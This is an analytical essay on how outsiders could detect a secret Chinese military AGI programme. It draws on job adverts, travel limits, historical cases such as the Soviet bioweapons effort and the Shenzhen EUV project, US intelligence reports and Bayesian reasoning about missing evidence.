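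The legal test for a "Chinese military company" covers much more than companies with close ties to the armed forces. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a reason of one or two sentences for each company. Alibaba, Baidu and the AI company SenseTime qualify because the Pentagon considers them affiliated with two civilian bodies, the commission that supervises state-owned companies and the industry ministry. Tencent is listed for an indirect affiliation with the PLA, which its one-sentence entry does not explain. None of the four entries mentions an AI model or a military contract. DeepSeek and Zhipu are not on the list.

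The Pentagon had published a nearly identical list in February and withdrawn it with little explanation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military*. Officials may have evidence they have not released, but the published reasons would apply to almost any large Chinese technology company.

Alibaba sued the US Defense Department in June. It told the court that it had no relationship with the state-assets commission and held no military certification or licence, according to *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026). It also argued that every company in China has to comply with the industry ministry, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate". The drone maker DJI lost a similar case in 2025 and has appealed.

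On 26 October a federal judge in San Jose ordered the government to stop enforcing a related rule that barred the Pentagon from doing business with anyone who lobbied for Alibaba. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) describes this as a win for Alibaba in its challenge to the list, but the order did not remove the company from the list.

A week earlier, the Department of Homeland Security had made public an order telling federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The department cited the company's servers in China and the risk that Chinese authorities could get sensitive American data. Chan Ho-Him reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far. The order's data security concerns have no bearing on whether DeepSeek is building anything for the PLA.

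None of the evidence that American officials have published shows that any of these companies is building AGI for the military.

### What can be learned from people

A laboratory that began secret work would have to change how it treated its staff, and some of those changes might be visible. Job adverts are the easiest evidence to collect. The PLA publishes lists of its civilian vacancies. Most AI posts could involve teaching, translation or image analysis. A group of vacancies for engineers who can train a large model across thousands of chips would be more significant, because a unit that only adapts downloaded models doesn't need them. A military university might still want such engineers to run a shared computing centre.

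A company's job advert might require political vetting or experience with classified projects, but firms that sell software to the police or to state banks could ask for the same things. An advert can also be out of date, or describe a post the company never fills.

Changes of employer take more work to follow, but the author lists on technical reports give analysts a starting point. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek papers and found that over half had never studied or worked outside China. An analyst could repeat the exercise each year to see where people went. If a dozen specialists in training large models left for the same defence institute, that would be hard to explain as chance. Single moves mean little, because companies compete for staff. Luo Fuli, for example, who had worked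 on one of DeepSeek's best-known models, went to the phone and car maker Xiaomi.

Scientists who vanish from public view have sometimes been doing secret work. The physicist Wang Ganchang took a false name in 1961 and disappeared for 17 years to help build China's nuclear weapons. But people in China drop out of sight for other reasons too. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, did so for about three months after criticising financial regulators in October 2020. Others are ill, under investigation or tired of publicity. Disappearances are particularly hard to notice among DeepSeek's staff, because Liang avoids drawing attention to individual researchers and most of them have little public profile.

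Travel limits have attracted the most attention. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that these travellers might reveal confidential information or that US authorities might detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely, and that the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports.

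People in secret military work face travel limits, so one would expect these reports if DeepSeek had joined a military programme. But one would expect them even if it had not, because DeepSeek has valuable trade secrets and American companies would like to hire its engineers. The state applies similar controls to people with no connection to AI. In 2025 the Journal reported that Beijing was tracking rare-earth specialists to stop them from taking their knowledge abroad, and some local authorities have collected schoolteachers' passports.

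Restrictions on only some of a laboratory's staff would be more informative than restrictions on all of them. Suppose ten people at a company had to surrender their passports, stopped appearing on its papers and began visiting a military site, while their colleagues carried on as before. Protecting trade secrets would not explain the visits, but outsiders would probably need a source inside the company to learn about them.

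### A military path without a military programme

A company that reached AGI with its investors' money would not count as a military AGI programme, even if the PLA copied its model immediately afterwards. The PLA could therefore obtain AGI even if the analysts who see no Manhattan Project in China are right.

If the PLA has no separate programme, its chances of getting AGI depend mostly on how well Chinese companies do. Outsiders can follow the companies' progress fairly closely while they publish their models and compete for customers. It would be much harder to notice when the state took control of a laboratory, because the staff, buildings and chips could all stay where they were. The laboratory might stop releasing its best model or merge with a rival, but it could do either for commercial reasons. Liang expects the number of Chinese model developers to shrink to three or four.

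## How secret programmes have been missed, imagined and exposed

Outsiders have often missed real secret programmes and feared ones that did not exist. A few well-documented cases show how long such mistakes can last and what ends them. We can't use these cases to estimate how often secret programmes are detected, because nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

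In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. It then greatly expanded its work on these weapons. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

Western intelligence agencies suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating, but badly underestimated the scale. One of their best clues came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew the subject well, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. The American government had also damaged its credibility in 1981 by accusing the Soviet Union of supplying a poison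 known as "yellow rain" for use in South-East Asia. Meselson and other scientists concluded that the yellow spots taken for poison were bee droppings.

A defector revealed how big the programme was. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while visiting Paris in October 1989, about sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, gave American officials a fuller account after he moved to the United States in 1992. In 1994 Meselson's own team showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

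The public found out later than the governments did. British and American leaders raised Pasechnik's account privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990 and kept most of the details secret. Satellites had photographed some of the sites, but the images couldn't show what the buildings were for, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax.

### A German bomb and Iraqi weapons

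During the Second World War, many Allied scientists believed that Germany was ahead in a race to build an atomic bomb. They had good reason to, because German chemists had discovered fission and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. But by mid-1942 German officials had decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and the remaining work was mostly on a small reactor.

Some of the evidence against a large German bomb project was public. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had left Germany and was working on the British bomb project, checked the lists of university lectures in a German physics journal. He found most physicists teaching their usual subjects in their usual places, which did not fit a crash programme. He argued from this that Germany probably did not have a large project, much as Flyorov had inferred a secret one from missing papers.

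By early 1944 British intelligence agreed with him, but the head of the American project, General Leslie Groves, wanted proof. An American mission following the Allied armies found it in November 1944, in a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The fear of a German bomb had lasted about five years. The American project continued anyway, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left it because Germany had no bomb.

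Iraq is a more troubling case because American intelligence agencies had far more information. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned that November and found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. In September 2004 an American-led survey team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

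The agencies made this mistake partly because they had underestimated Iraq before. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found an Iraqi nuclear programme much larger than the agencies had expected, and analysts did not want to be fooled again. They took Iraq's evasiveness as a sign that it was hiding weapons, but Saddam Hussein had other reasons to be evasive, including a wish to keep Iran unsure whether he had any.

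An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, also misled American officials. He described mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and they used his account in public before their own analysts had questioned him properly. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. By contrast, Pasechnik and Alibek, the defectors who exposed the Soviet programme, had run parts of it, and their accounts could be checked against each other. A single engineer's account of working on a Chinese AGI project would need similar corroboration.

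### Missile silos in the desert

Researchers without access to classified information have also exposed a major Chinese military project. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, announced that China was building about 120 missile silos near Yumen in Gansu province. Eveleth had searched commercial satellite images of China's northern deserts for inflatable domes like those covering silos at a known training site. Within two months other researchers had found two more silo fields, in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia.

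Most outsiders had believed China had only about 20 silos for long-range missiles. The search overturned that belief just over a year after construction began at Yumen. Some Chinese commentators suggested the site was a wind farm, but the Pentagon confirmed all three fields that November.

American commanders had been warning for months that China's nuclear arsenal was growing fast, without saying where. After the second discovery, US Strategic Command said the public was finding out what the command had been saying all along. So the government probably found the silos before the outside researchers did, but the researchers published evidence that anyone could check. The images could not show how many silos held missiles.

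### The chip-making machine in Shenzhen

The closest recent parallel to a secret Chinese AGI programme is a project to build a machine for making advanced chips. Reuters described the project in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025).

The machine uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells such machines, which cost around $250 million each. It has never sold one to a customer in China, because the Dutch government has blocked the sales under American pressure. Without them, Chinese factories struggle to make the most powerful AI chips.

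According to Reuters, a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype chipmaking machine in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The project hid its staff as well as its machine. One veteran engineer from ASML received a large signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. He recognised former colleagues there who were also using aliases. Recruits learned that the work was classified and that nobody outside could know what they were building or that they were there. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, but it kept its teams apart so that few employees knew the full scope. Some staff slept on site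 during the week, and those on sensitive work had limited access to phones.

People were again the main source. Two people with knowledge of the project gave Reuters most of its account of the prototype, and others confirmed parts of it, including the false identity cards. Four people familiar with Huawei's operations described the company's role. All the sources on the project asked for anonymity. Two ASML employees in the Netherlands said Huawei recruiters had approached them since 2020.

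#### What was already public

China's goal of making its own advanced chips was public. State media had reported that Ding Xuexiang, a close ally of Xi, ran the country's chip strategy. Government documents offered foreign-trained specialists signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). An optics institute in Changchun, which one source said had solved a key problem with the prototype, advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers in March 2025.

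Patents also pointed to Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology. He had moved to a Shanghai optics institute, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Sellers on Alibaba's auction site were offering old ASML equipment, a possible source of parts.

An analyst who had put these records together could have concluded that China was working hard on EUV, and roughly where the work was happening. But the records didn't show that anyone had assembled a whole machine. In April 2025, probably after the prototype was finished, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about commercial production, since ASML built its own first prototype in 2001 and did not have a commercial product until 2019.

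So outsiders knew the aim throughout the six-year government effort, but learned of the prototype only several months after it was finished. A military AGI programme might leave a similar trail of recruitment drives, patents and purchases, but the trail would be harder to recognise. Ordinary AI companies also recruit engineers and buy chips, whereas few organisations have a reason to hire EUV specialists.

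The case also shows that a lack of visible signs is only limited reassurance. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in September 2025 that there were no signs of a Manhattan-type investment in AGI. By then the Shenzhen prototype had existed for months, and the project's own workers compared it to the Manhattan Project. The article was about AGI, so the prototype doesn't contradict it, but the project shows that China can organise thousands of people in secret around a technology it considers vital.

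#### How well the story has held up

The central claim that a working prototype exists still depends on the two anonymous sources. Neither Huawei nor the Chinese government responded to Reuters. Later reports are consistent with the claim but do not confirm it. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described an EUV prototype that had still made no chips. In October, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said that China was developing EUV lithography but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

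In the same month as Yu's remarks, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, openly presented a prototype EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. The prototype produces 15 watts, a small fraction of what a commercial machine needs.

China has hidden one EUV machine but let a company show off part of another. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) asked two South Korean specialists why such work gets publicity. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought China might want to persuade Washington that export controls were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects need to show results and attract funding. Both explanations are plausible, and either could apply to AI. A Chinese laboratory might boast about a model to win funding while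 the military kept a project secret.

Reuters also had a kind of source that an AGI project might not provide. The Shenzhen team relied on engineers who had worked for a Dutch company and had former colleagues there. Chinese AI laboratories can recruit at home, as DeepSeek largely has, so reporters outside China would have fewer people to ask.

### What American agencies say in public

Intelligence agencies have secret sources, so their public statements could contain hints that are missing from other open sources. The main American one, the *Annual Threat Assessment* published in March (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century". It describes China as "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and says China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030".

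They then say that China is "driving AI adoption at scale" with its large workforce, data, government money and foreign partnerships. This is close to Chan's account of Chinese policy. Neither the AI section nor the sections on China mention AGI or a military programme to build it. The closest passage is a general warning that humans must keep control of the machines.

The Department of War's latest annual report on China's military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, came out in December 2025 and mostly covers 2024. It says that China expects AI to be critical to "the next revolution in military affairs" and that progress on language models had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American ones. It lists coding for cyber operations, help with decisions and tailored propaganda among the military uses.

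The same paper describes the AI features China advertised in weapons at a 2024 air show as either "aspirational future-oriented claims" or "modest present-day AI capabilities for narrow applications". According to the paper, military-civil fusion gives the PLA a chance to put private companies' breakthroughs into its own systems. This supports the possibility that the military expects to use what commercial laboratories build. The paper's passages on AI and emerging technology do not mention AGI either.

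American intelligence officials are aware of the idea, so ignorance does not explain the omission. In July 2025 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive but that the agency was preparing for it. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June 2026 would have set up an initiative to study AGI, including competition with China over it. Its sponsors evidently wanted more analysis of the subject, but the text contains no claim about what China is doing.

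The allied agency's public statement most relevant to these cases is Dutch intelligence's warning in April 2025 that China had used "extensive espionage programmes" to obtain Western technology, and had recruited scientists and employees of high-tech companies. Reuters quoted this warning in its account of the Shenzhen project, but the quoted passage does not mention AGI or show that Dutch officials knew about the prototype. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) relayed one China watcher's view that the project was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

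### Why their silence settles little

An unclassified report leaves out most of what its authors know. The threat assessment's foreword offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting". The assessment also focuses on threats during the next year, so its authors could reasonably have left out a project they expected to take five years.

The agencies even omit things that the government has already made public. In December 2025 the Pentagon named Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had penetrated critical American infrastructure. The threat assessment came out three months later. Its cyber section says that China is preparing for attacks on such targets but does not name the campaign. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the assessment left out disinformation. The Pentagon's report had covered Chinese disinformation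 at some length, including a fake video of the president of the Philippines.

The Pentagon's report has also become shorter. The Federation of American Scientists called it "slimmed down", and Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, says it concentrates on new developments instead of repeating general background. A subject can therefore disappear from the report even if officials haven't changed their minds about it.

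Even the agencies' secret information has limits. According to the threat assessment's section on weapons of mass destruction, technologies with both civilian and military uses make new programmes harder to detect. Budget figures show how much could escape notice. The Pentagon estimates that China spent $304 billion to $377 billion on defence in 2024, compared with an announced budget of $231 billion, and notes that China does not publish its military research spending.

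The low and high ends of the Pentagon's estimate of China's spending are $73 billion apart. Servers for a cluster of 100,000 AI chips would cost about one-fiftieth of that, at the $1.45 billion estimated earlier. A frontier AGI programme could therefore fit within that range without anyone noticing it in the total.

The lack of even a vague public warning is still slight evidence that the agencies had not found a large programme by March 2026. Many American officials want tighter export controls and more money for AI, and evidence of a Chinese military AGI programme would help them get both. If the agencies had strong evidence of a large programme, they would be under pressure to release some of it. Their silence is much weaker evidence against a small programme, or one they had not detected.

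### Reasons to overstate and to withhold

Officials who warn of a threat can gain money, authority and support for policies they already favour. They are also usually blamed more for missing a real danger than for raising a false alarm. Both incentives favoured warning about Iraq in 2002, when the American government also wanted to make a public case against it. An American official who accused China of secretly building AGI would have similar reasons to exaggerate, especially while Congress was considering new spending or restrictions.

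Governments also have reasons to stay quiet. A detailed accusation can reveal to Beijing which official has been talking or which network an agency has broken into. It can also hinder diplomacy, as Pasechnik's account might have done in 1990. The preface to the Pentagon's 2025 report says that relations with China are "stronger than they have been in many years" and promises to build on this progress. Accusing China of a secret race to AGI would not have fitted that message.

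Critics have seen political choices in other recent reports. Tucker's *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats* (2026) says that a September report to Congress masked depleted American arsenals and a retreat from European defence. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the threat assessment understates both China's plans for Taiwan and cyber risks. The article favours a tougher policy, which is a motive for finding the threat understated, but the omission of Volt Typhoon gives its argument some support.

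A statement that goes against its author's interests deserves more weight. If an administration that wanted good relations with Beijing announced that it had found a Chinese military AGI programme, and released some evidence, its claim would be more convincing than the same claim from an agency asking for a bigger budget. A denial would be most convincing from officials who wanted a crash programme of their own.

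### How an AI programme would differ

The silo fields were easy to identify once someone had found them. They consisted of more than a hundred similar construction sites, spaced a few kilometres apart in empty desert, and no civilian industry builds anything like them. A military data centre, however, could look the same as one of Alibaba's. Its operators could also test a model inside the building, without test flights or explosions that foreign sensors could detect.

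Frontier AI, however, needs far more equipment than biological weapons do. A Soviet institute could do dangerous work with laboratory glassware and a few fermentation tanks. China could hardly hide a site big enough for the 100-day training run described earlier, though it did keep two exascale supercomputers out of the official rankings. It could more easily leave the site in plain view and say it belonged to a cloud company.

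That story would be believable because China has a large and genuine AI industry. The Soviet Union had to create a civilian organisation as cover for much of its biological weapons work. The Shenzhen team had no domestic EUV industry to hide in, so it had to recruit from one foreign company and salvage parts from old machines, which left unusual traces. A military AI programme could hire from Chinese laboratories, buy ordinary servers and start from an open-weight model.

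Developing biological weapons broke a treaty, and the UN Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm. No treaty forbids AGI, so China would have less to lose by admitting to a programme. Its main reason for secrecy would be to avoid provoking an American response. But the lack of a treaty also means that inspectors, who had a right to visit sites in Iraq, have no right to visit Chinese data centres.

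The most important difference between these cases and an AI programme may be time. Outsiders took about a year to find the silos and sixteen years to learn the true scale of the Soviet programme. The Shenzhen project was slow enough that reporters exposed it while it was still years from making chips. An AI programme with enough hardware could train a new model in a few months, so even a leak as quick as the one from Shenzhen might come after the model was in use.

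## Combining weak and missing evidence

Outsiders have missed secret programmes for years, so finding no sign of one in China can't prove that none exists. A failed search is still some evidence against a programme, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much. The past cases don't supply the detection rates that the rule needs, so the probabilities below only illustrate the reasoning and aren't estimates of how likely a Chinese programme is.

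### Bayes' rule

Evidence should raise belief in a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and lower belief if it is less probable. Let H stand for "a secret military AGI programme exists" and E for the evidence. The rule is:

*P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]*

P(H) is the probability of a programme before anyone looks at the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the programme exists.

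Suppose an analyst puts the chance that China's military has an AGI programme at 10 percent. Suppose also that open sources would reveal a real programme 30 percent of the time and would never falsely indicate one. Among 1,000 countries in China's position, 100 would have a programme, and open sources would reveal 30 of them. The other 970 would include 70 with a hidden programme and 900 with none. If a search finds nothing, the chance of a programme is therefore 70 in 970, or about 7.2 percent. If open sources revealed 90 percent of programmes, only 10 would stay hidden, and the chance would fall to 10 in 910, or about 1.1 percent.

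The calculation is quicker with odds. The analyst multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by a ratio of 0.7 gives odds of 0.7 to 9, which is again a probability of 7.2 percent.

When a search is weak, the conclusion depends heavily on the analyst's starting estimate. If a search with a 30 percent detection rate finds nothing, an analyst who starts at 1 percent ends at 0.7 percent, while one who starts at 50 percent ends at 41 percent. Two analysts can therefore reason correctly from the same tenders and plans and still disagree.

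The assumption of no false alarms is too generous because it would make a single report conclusive, and Curveball's invented laboratories show the danger of treating a report that way. If open sources reported a programme 5 percent of the time when none existed, a report would raise the estimate from 10 to 40 percent. Finding no report would lower it to 7.6 percent, nearly the same as if there were no false alarms.

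### Sources that fail together

Three independent sources, each with a 30 percent chance of detecting a real programme, would all miss it 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Finding nothing in any of them would lower the estimated probability that a programme exists from 10 to about 3.7 percent. But if one secrecy system hides the programme from all three together, the second and third sources add no information, and the estimate stays at the 7.2 percent reached after the first.

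The truth is probably in between. Suppose there is an even chance that a strict order keeps evidence of the programme out of all three sources, and that without such an order each source would have a 60 percent chance of revealing it. Each source still has a 30 percent chance overall, but finding nothing in any of the three now lowers the estimate only to about 5.6 percent.

Chinese tenders, university papers and company records are closer to one source than to three, because a single decision to keep a project secret can keep it out of all of them. Satellite images and foreign chip records are more independent, since Chinese officials don't control them. A programme inside a commercial data centre could still go undetected in both.

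Expert opinion has the same problem. According to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, the prevailing expert view is that China is not pursuing AGI. Many of those experts rely on the same plans and speeches, so agreement among ten of them is much less than ten times as informative as one expert's opinion.

A lack of evidence also counts against the claim that China's military is pursuing AGI only if someone has looked for that evidence. The summary of CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* calls the study a "one-shot" effort in need of a long-term sponsor, and says the United States and its allies lacked the means to gather sufficiently detailed information. If nobody repeats such a study, a lack of newer findings does not count against the claim.

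### Separate estimates for large and small programmes

A single detection rate hides the most important difference between possible programmes, which is how many chips they need. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which need enrichment plants and leave radioactive traces. AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which are available in dozens of places. Even so, a programme that needs 146,000 advanced chips is far easier to find than one that needs 2,000.

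The table divides the same 10 percent among three kinds of programme and shows what happens if outsiders find nothing.

| Possibility | Starting chance | Chance that outsiders would recognise it | Chance after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large programme on its own site | 1% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Large programme inside a commercial data centre | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Small programme | 7% | 5% | 6.8% |
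| No secret programme | 90% | – | 91.4% |

*All figures are illustrative and assume no false alarms.*

The chance of a large programme on its own site falls by four-fifths, the chance of a small one barely changes, and the total falls only from 10 to 8.6 percent. An analyst who reported only the total would hide how differently the evidence affects the two kinds of programme.

The second row has a low recognition rate because satellites can find a large commercial campus without showing who is using it. Analysts who are confident they would see the buildings should still use a lower figure for their chance of recognising the programme.

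### Chan's three signs

In February 2026, Chan asked how outsiders could know that Beijing was not secretly sprinting towards AGI. His main answer was to watch three things the government does. These are good tests for an all-out national race, but they have to be tested separately as signs of a secret military programme running alongside an ordinary civilian policy.

**Caution over Nvidia chips.** Chan argued that a government sprinting towards AGI would have rushed to import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that in July Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but had to say how many they wanted and why. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) quoted analysts who thought that Beijing wanted to "temporarily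 ease the training bottleneck" and was still aiming for self-sufficiency. Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026) said that the two companies had reportedly received 10,000 chips each by August.

Far more chips, about 600,000 H200s, were still in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report that relied on anonymous sources. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so that stock could have simultaneously powered four of the 100-day frontier runs described earlier. Chinese companies badly wanted the chips, and AsiaOne reports that the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $840,000).

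This is strong evidence against a national race but much weaker evidence against a military programme, which could use Huawei's chips and might distrust American ones for secret work. Washington had also approved sales of American chips only to named companies. The limits count slightly against a large military programme, because they push companies to buy the Huawei chips that such a programme would need. A government short of chips for a secret project could have let Alibaba buy Nvidia's and kept more of Huawei's for itself.

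The sign has since become harder to interpret. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper line, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A future fall in imports could therefore result from a decision by Nvidia or Washington rather than from caution in Beijing.

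Chan saw no sign that Beijing was centralising compute by taking data centres away from Alibaba or Tencent. Transformer's article found none after the March five-year plan either, and Huawei and VNET still ran the two large Inner Mongolian campuses in the summer. China is building a national network to link its scattered computing centres, but Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, described it as a long-term effort to use those centres more efficiently, according to Chan.

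Again, this is strong evidence against a national race but very weak evidence against a secret programme. A 100-day frontier run would need about 7 percent of China's AI compute, so the military could take that much and leave the rest in place. But it might have to draw on more than one city. Hannas and colleagues report that Wuhan had several networks of computing centres with a projected total of 30 exaflops in 2025. That equals about 30,000 H100s, a fifth of what the run would need.

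**Support for open-weight models.** Chan expected a government racing toward AGI to make companies keep their best models closed. In February, Chinese companies were still publishing theirs, with Beijing's encouragement. In September, CNAS still described Chinese open models as "increasingly capable" and asked how the United States should regulate them. But Beijing's October proposal to limit exports of certain advanced models may be the start of the kind of shift Chan told readers to watch for.

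A military programme would have little reason to object to open models, since it could build on them for free while keeping its own model secret. A busy open industry would also make the programme's purchases look ordinary. Chan adds that a government with something to hide would probably stop company founders from talking about AGI. But it might leave them alone, since a sudden silence after years of such talk would attract attention.

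The table puts illustrative numbers on this reasoning.

| Sign | Chance of seeing it in a national race | Chance of seeing it with a secret military programme | Chance of seeing it with no AGI aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Nvidia imports | 20% | 65% | 70% |
| No centralising of compute | 20% | 85% | 90% |
| Support for open-weight models | 30% | 75% | 80% |

An analyst can compare each kind of AGI effort separately with the possibility that there is no AGI aim, starting with a 10 percent chance that the effort exists. If the three signs are independent, they lower the chance of a national race to about 0.3 percent, but the chance of a secret programme only to 8.4 percent. They probably aren't independent, because one preference for self-reliance and wide adoption could explain all three. If the analyst treats them as a single sign and counts only the most informative one, the chance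 is 2.4 percent for a national race and 9.4 percent for a secret programme.

Chan therefore has good reason to say that Beijing's actions don't support an "all-out, state-driven rush", but the same evidence can't rule out a secret programme.

### Competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from picking a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then assesses how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, one piece at a time. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits all of them equally, however striking it is. They prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour, and finally check whether that choice depends on one or two doubtful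 items.

Heuer's method works best when only one explanation can be true, but the four possibilities set out at the start can overlap. So in the table, "for" means the evidence is more likely if that possibility is true than if it is false. "Neutral" means the evidence changes the odds by less than about a tenth.

| Evidence | State has no AGI aim | State openly supports AGI research | Military waits for companies | Secret military programme |
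|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGAI and its key laboratory | Against | Strongly for | Neutral | Neutral |
| General AI in the five-year plan | Weakly against | For | Neutral | Neutral |
| No AGI in the AI+ plan | Weakly for | Weakly against | Neutral | Neutral |
| PLA tenders for DeepSeek tools | Neutral | Neutral | For | Neutral |
| PLA Daily article on AGI | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Weakly against |
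| Limits on Nvidia imports | Weakly for | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| No public American claim of a large programme | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Weakly against |
| Secrecy about military AI | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

The last row, on secrecy, would drop out, although people often cite secrecy as evidence. BIGAI matters most, because without it the case for open state support would depend on the translation of half a sentence in the five-year plan. The final column is nearly all neutral because most of the public evidence is about something other than a secret military programme, and adding more rows of the same kind would not help.

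Counting the entries in a column would be a mistake because it treats strong and weak evidence alike and counts related items twice. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published an experiment with 50 intelligence analysts, and found only mixed evidence that the method itself reduced the tendency to favour one's first idea. The method is still useful here because it requires the analyst to write down a judgement that others can dispute.

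### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging is analysts' term for assuming that a foreign government thinks like one's own. Chan sees this in Washington, where people reason that if the United States is racing to AGI, China must be doing the same. He thinks the United States is the outlier, and that Beijing's view of AI is closer to that of much of the rest of the world.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. Chan's test with Nvidia chips assumes that a government in a hurry would buy the best hardware available, as an American laboratory would. Chinese leaders who wanted AGI but expected Washington to cut off supplies might accept slower progress with domestic chips. A Western analyst who doubts that AGI is near might also assume that Xi's advisers share those doubts.

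China's past behaviour is a better guide to whether its military is pursuing AGI than American ambition or doubt. The Shenzhen chip-machine project, for example, shows that Beijing will work in secret to build a technology it considers vital when it can't buy it. To apply that precedent to AGI, an analyst would need some evidence that Chinese leaders also consider AGI vital.

### "No evidence proves good hiding"

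Finding no evidence of a Chinese programme can lower the estimated probability that one exists or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a country without a programme will never show real signs of one, while a country with a programme sometimes will. The lack of evidence therefore can't support the argument, which some people make, that China has a well-hidden programme.

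In the worked example, the analyst starts with a 10 percent estimate that the programme exists. The search has a 3 percent chance of finding it, which would raise the estimate to 100 percent, and a 97 percent chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 7.2 percent. Weighted by their chances, the two results average to the original 10 percent. So if a leaked document would be evidence for a programme, the absence of leaks is at least slight evidence against one.

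Flyorov's inference from missing fission papers is consistent with this rule. He observed that an active field had stopped publishing, which is more likely if a secret project exists. An analyst has no such change to observe when a programme has never produced a paper, a leak or a building.

A sceptic can also make a claim impossible to test. If a sceptic reads every mention of 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI", assumes every military computing cluster is for weather forecasting and dismisses every insider's account as invention, no discovery could count as evidence of a programme. Both sides should say in advance what findings would change their minds, and by how much.

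### Wording the result

Even a carefully reasoned estimate can mislead if it is worded vaguely. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.
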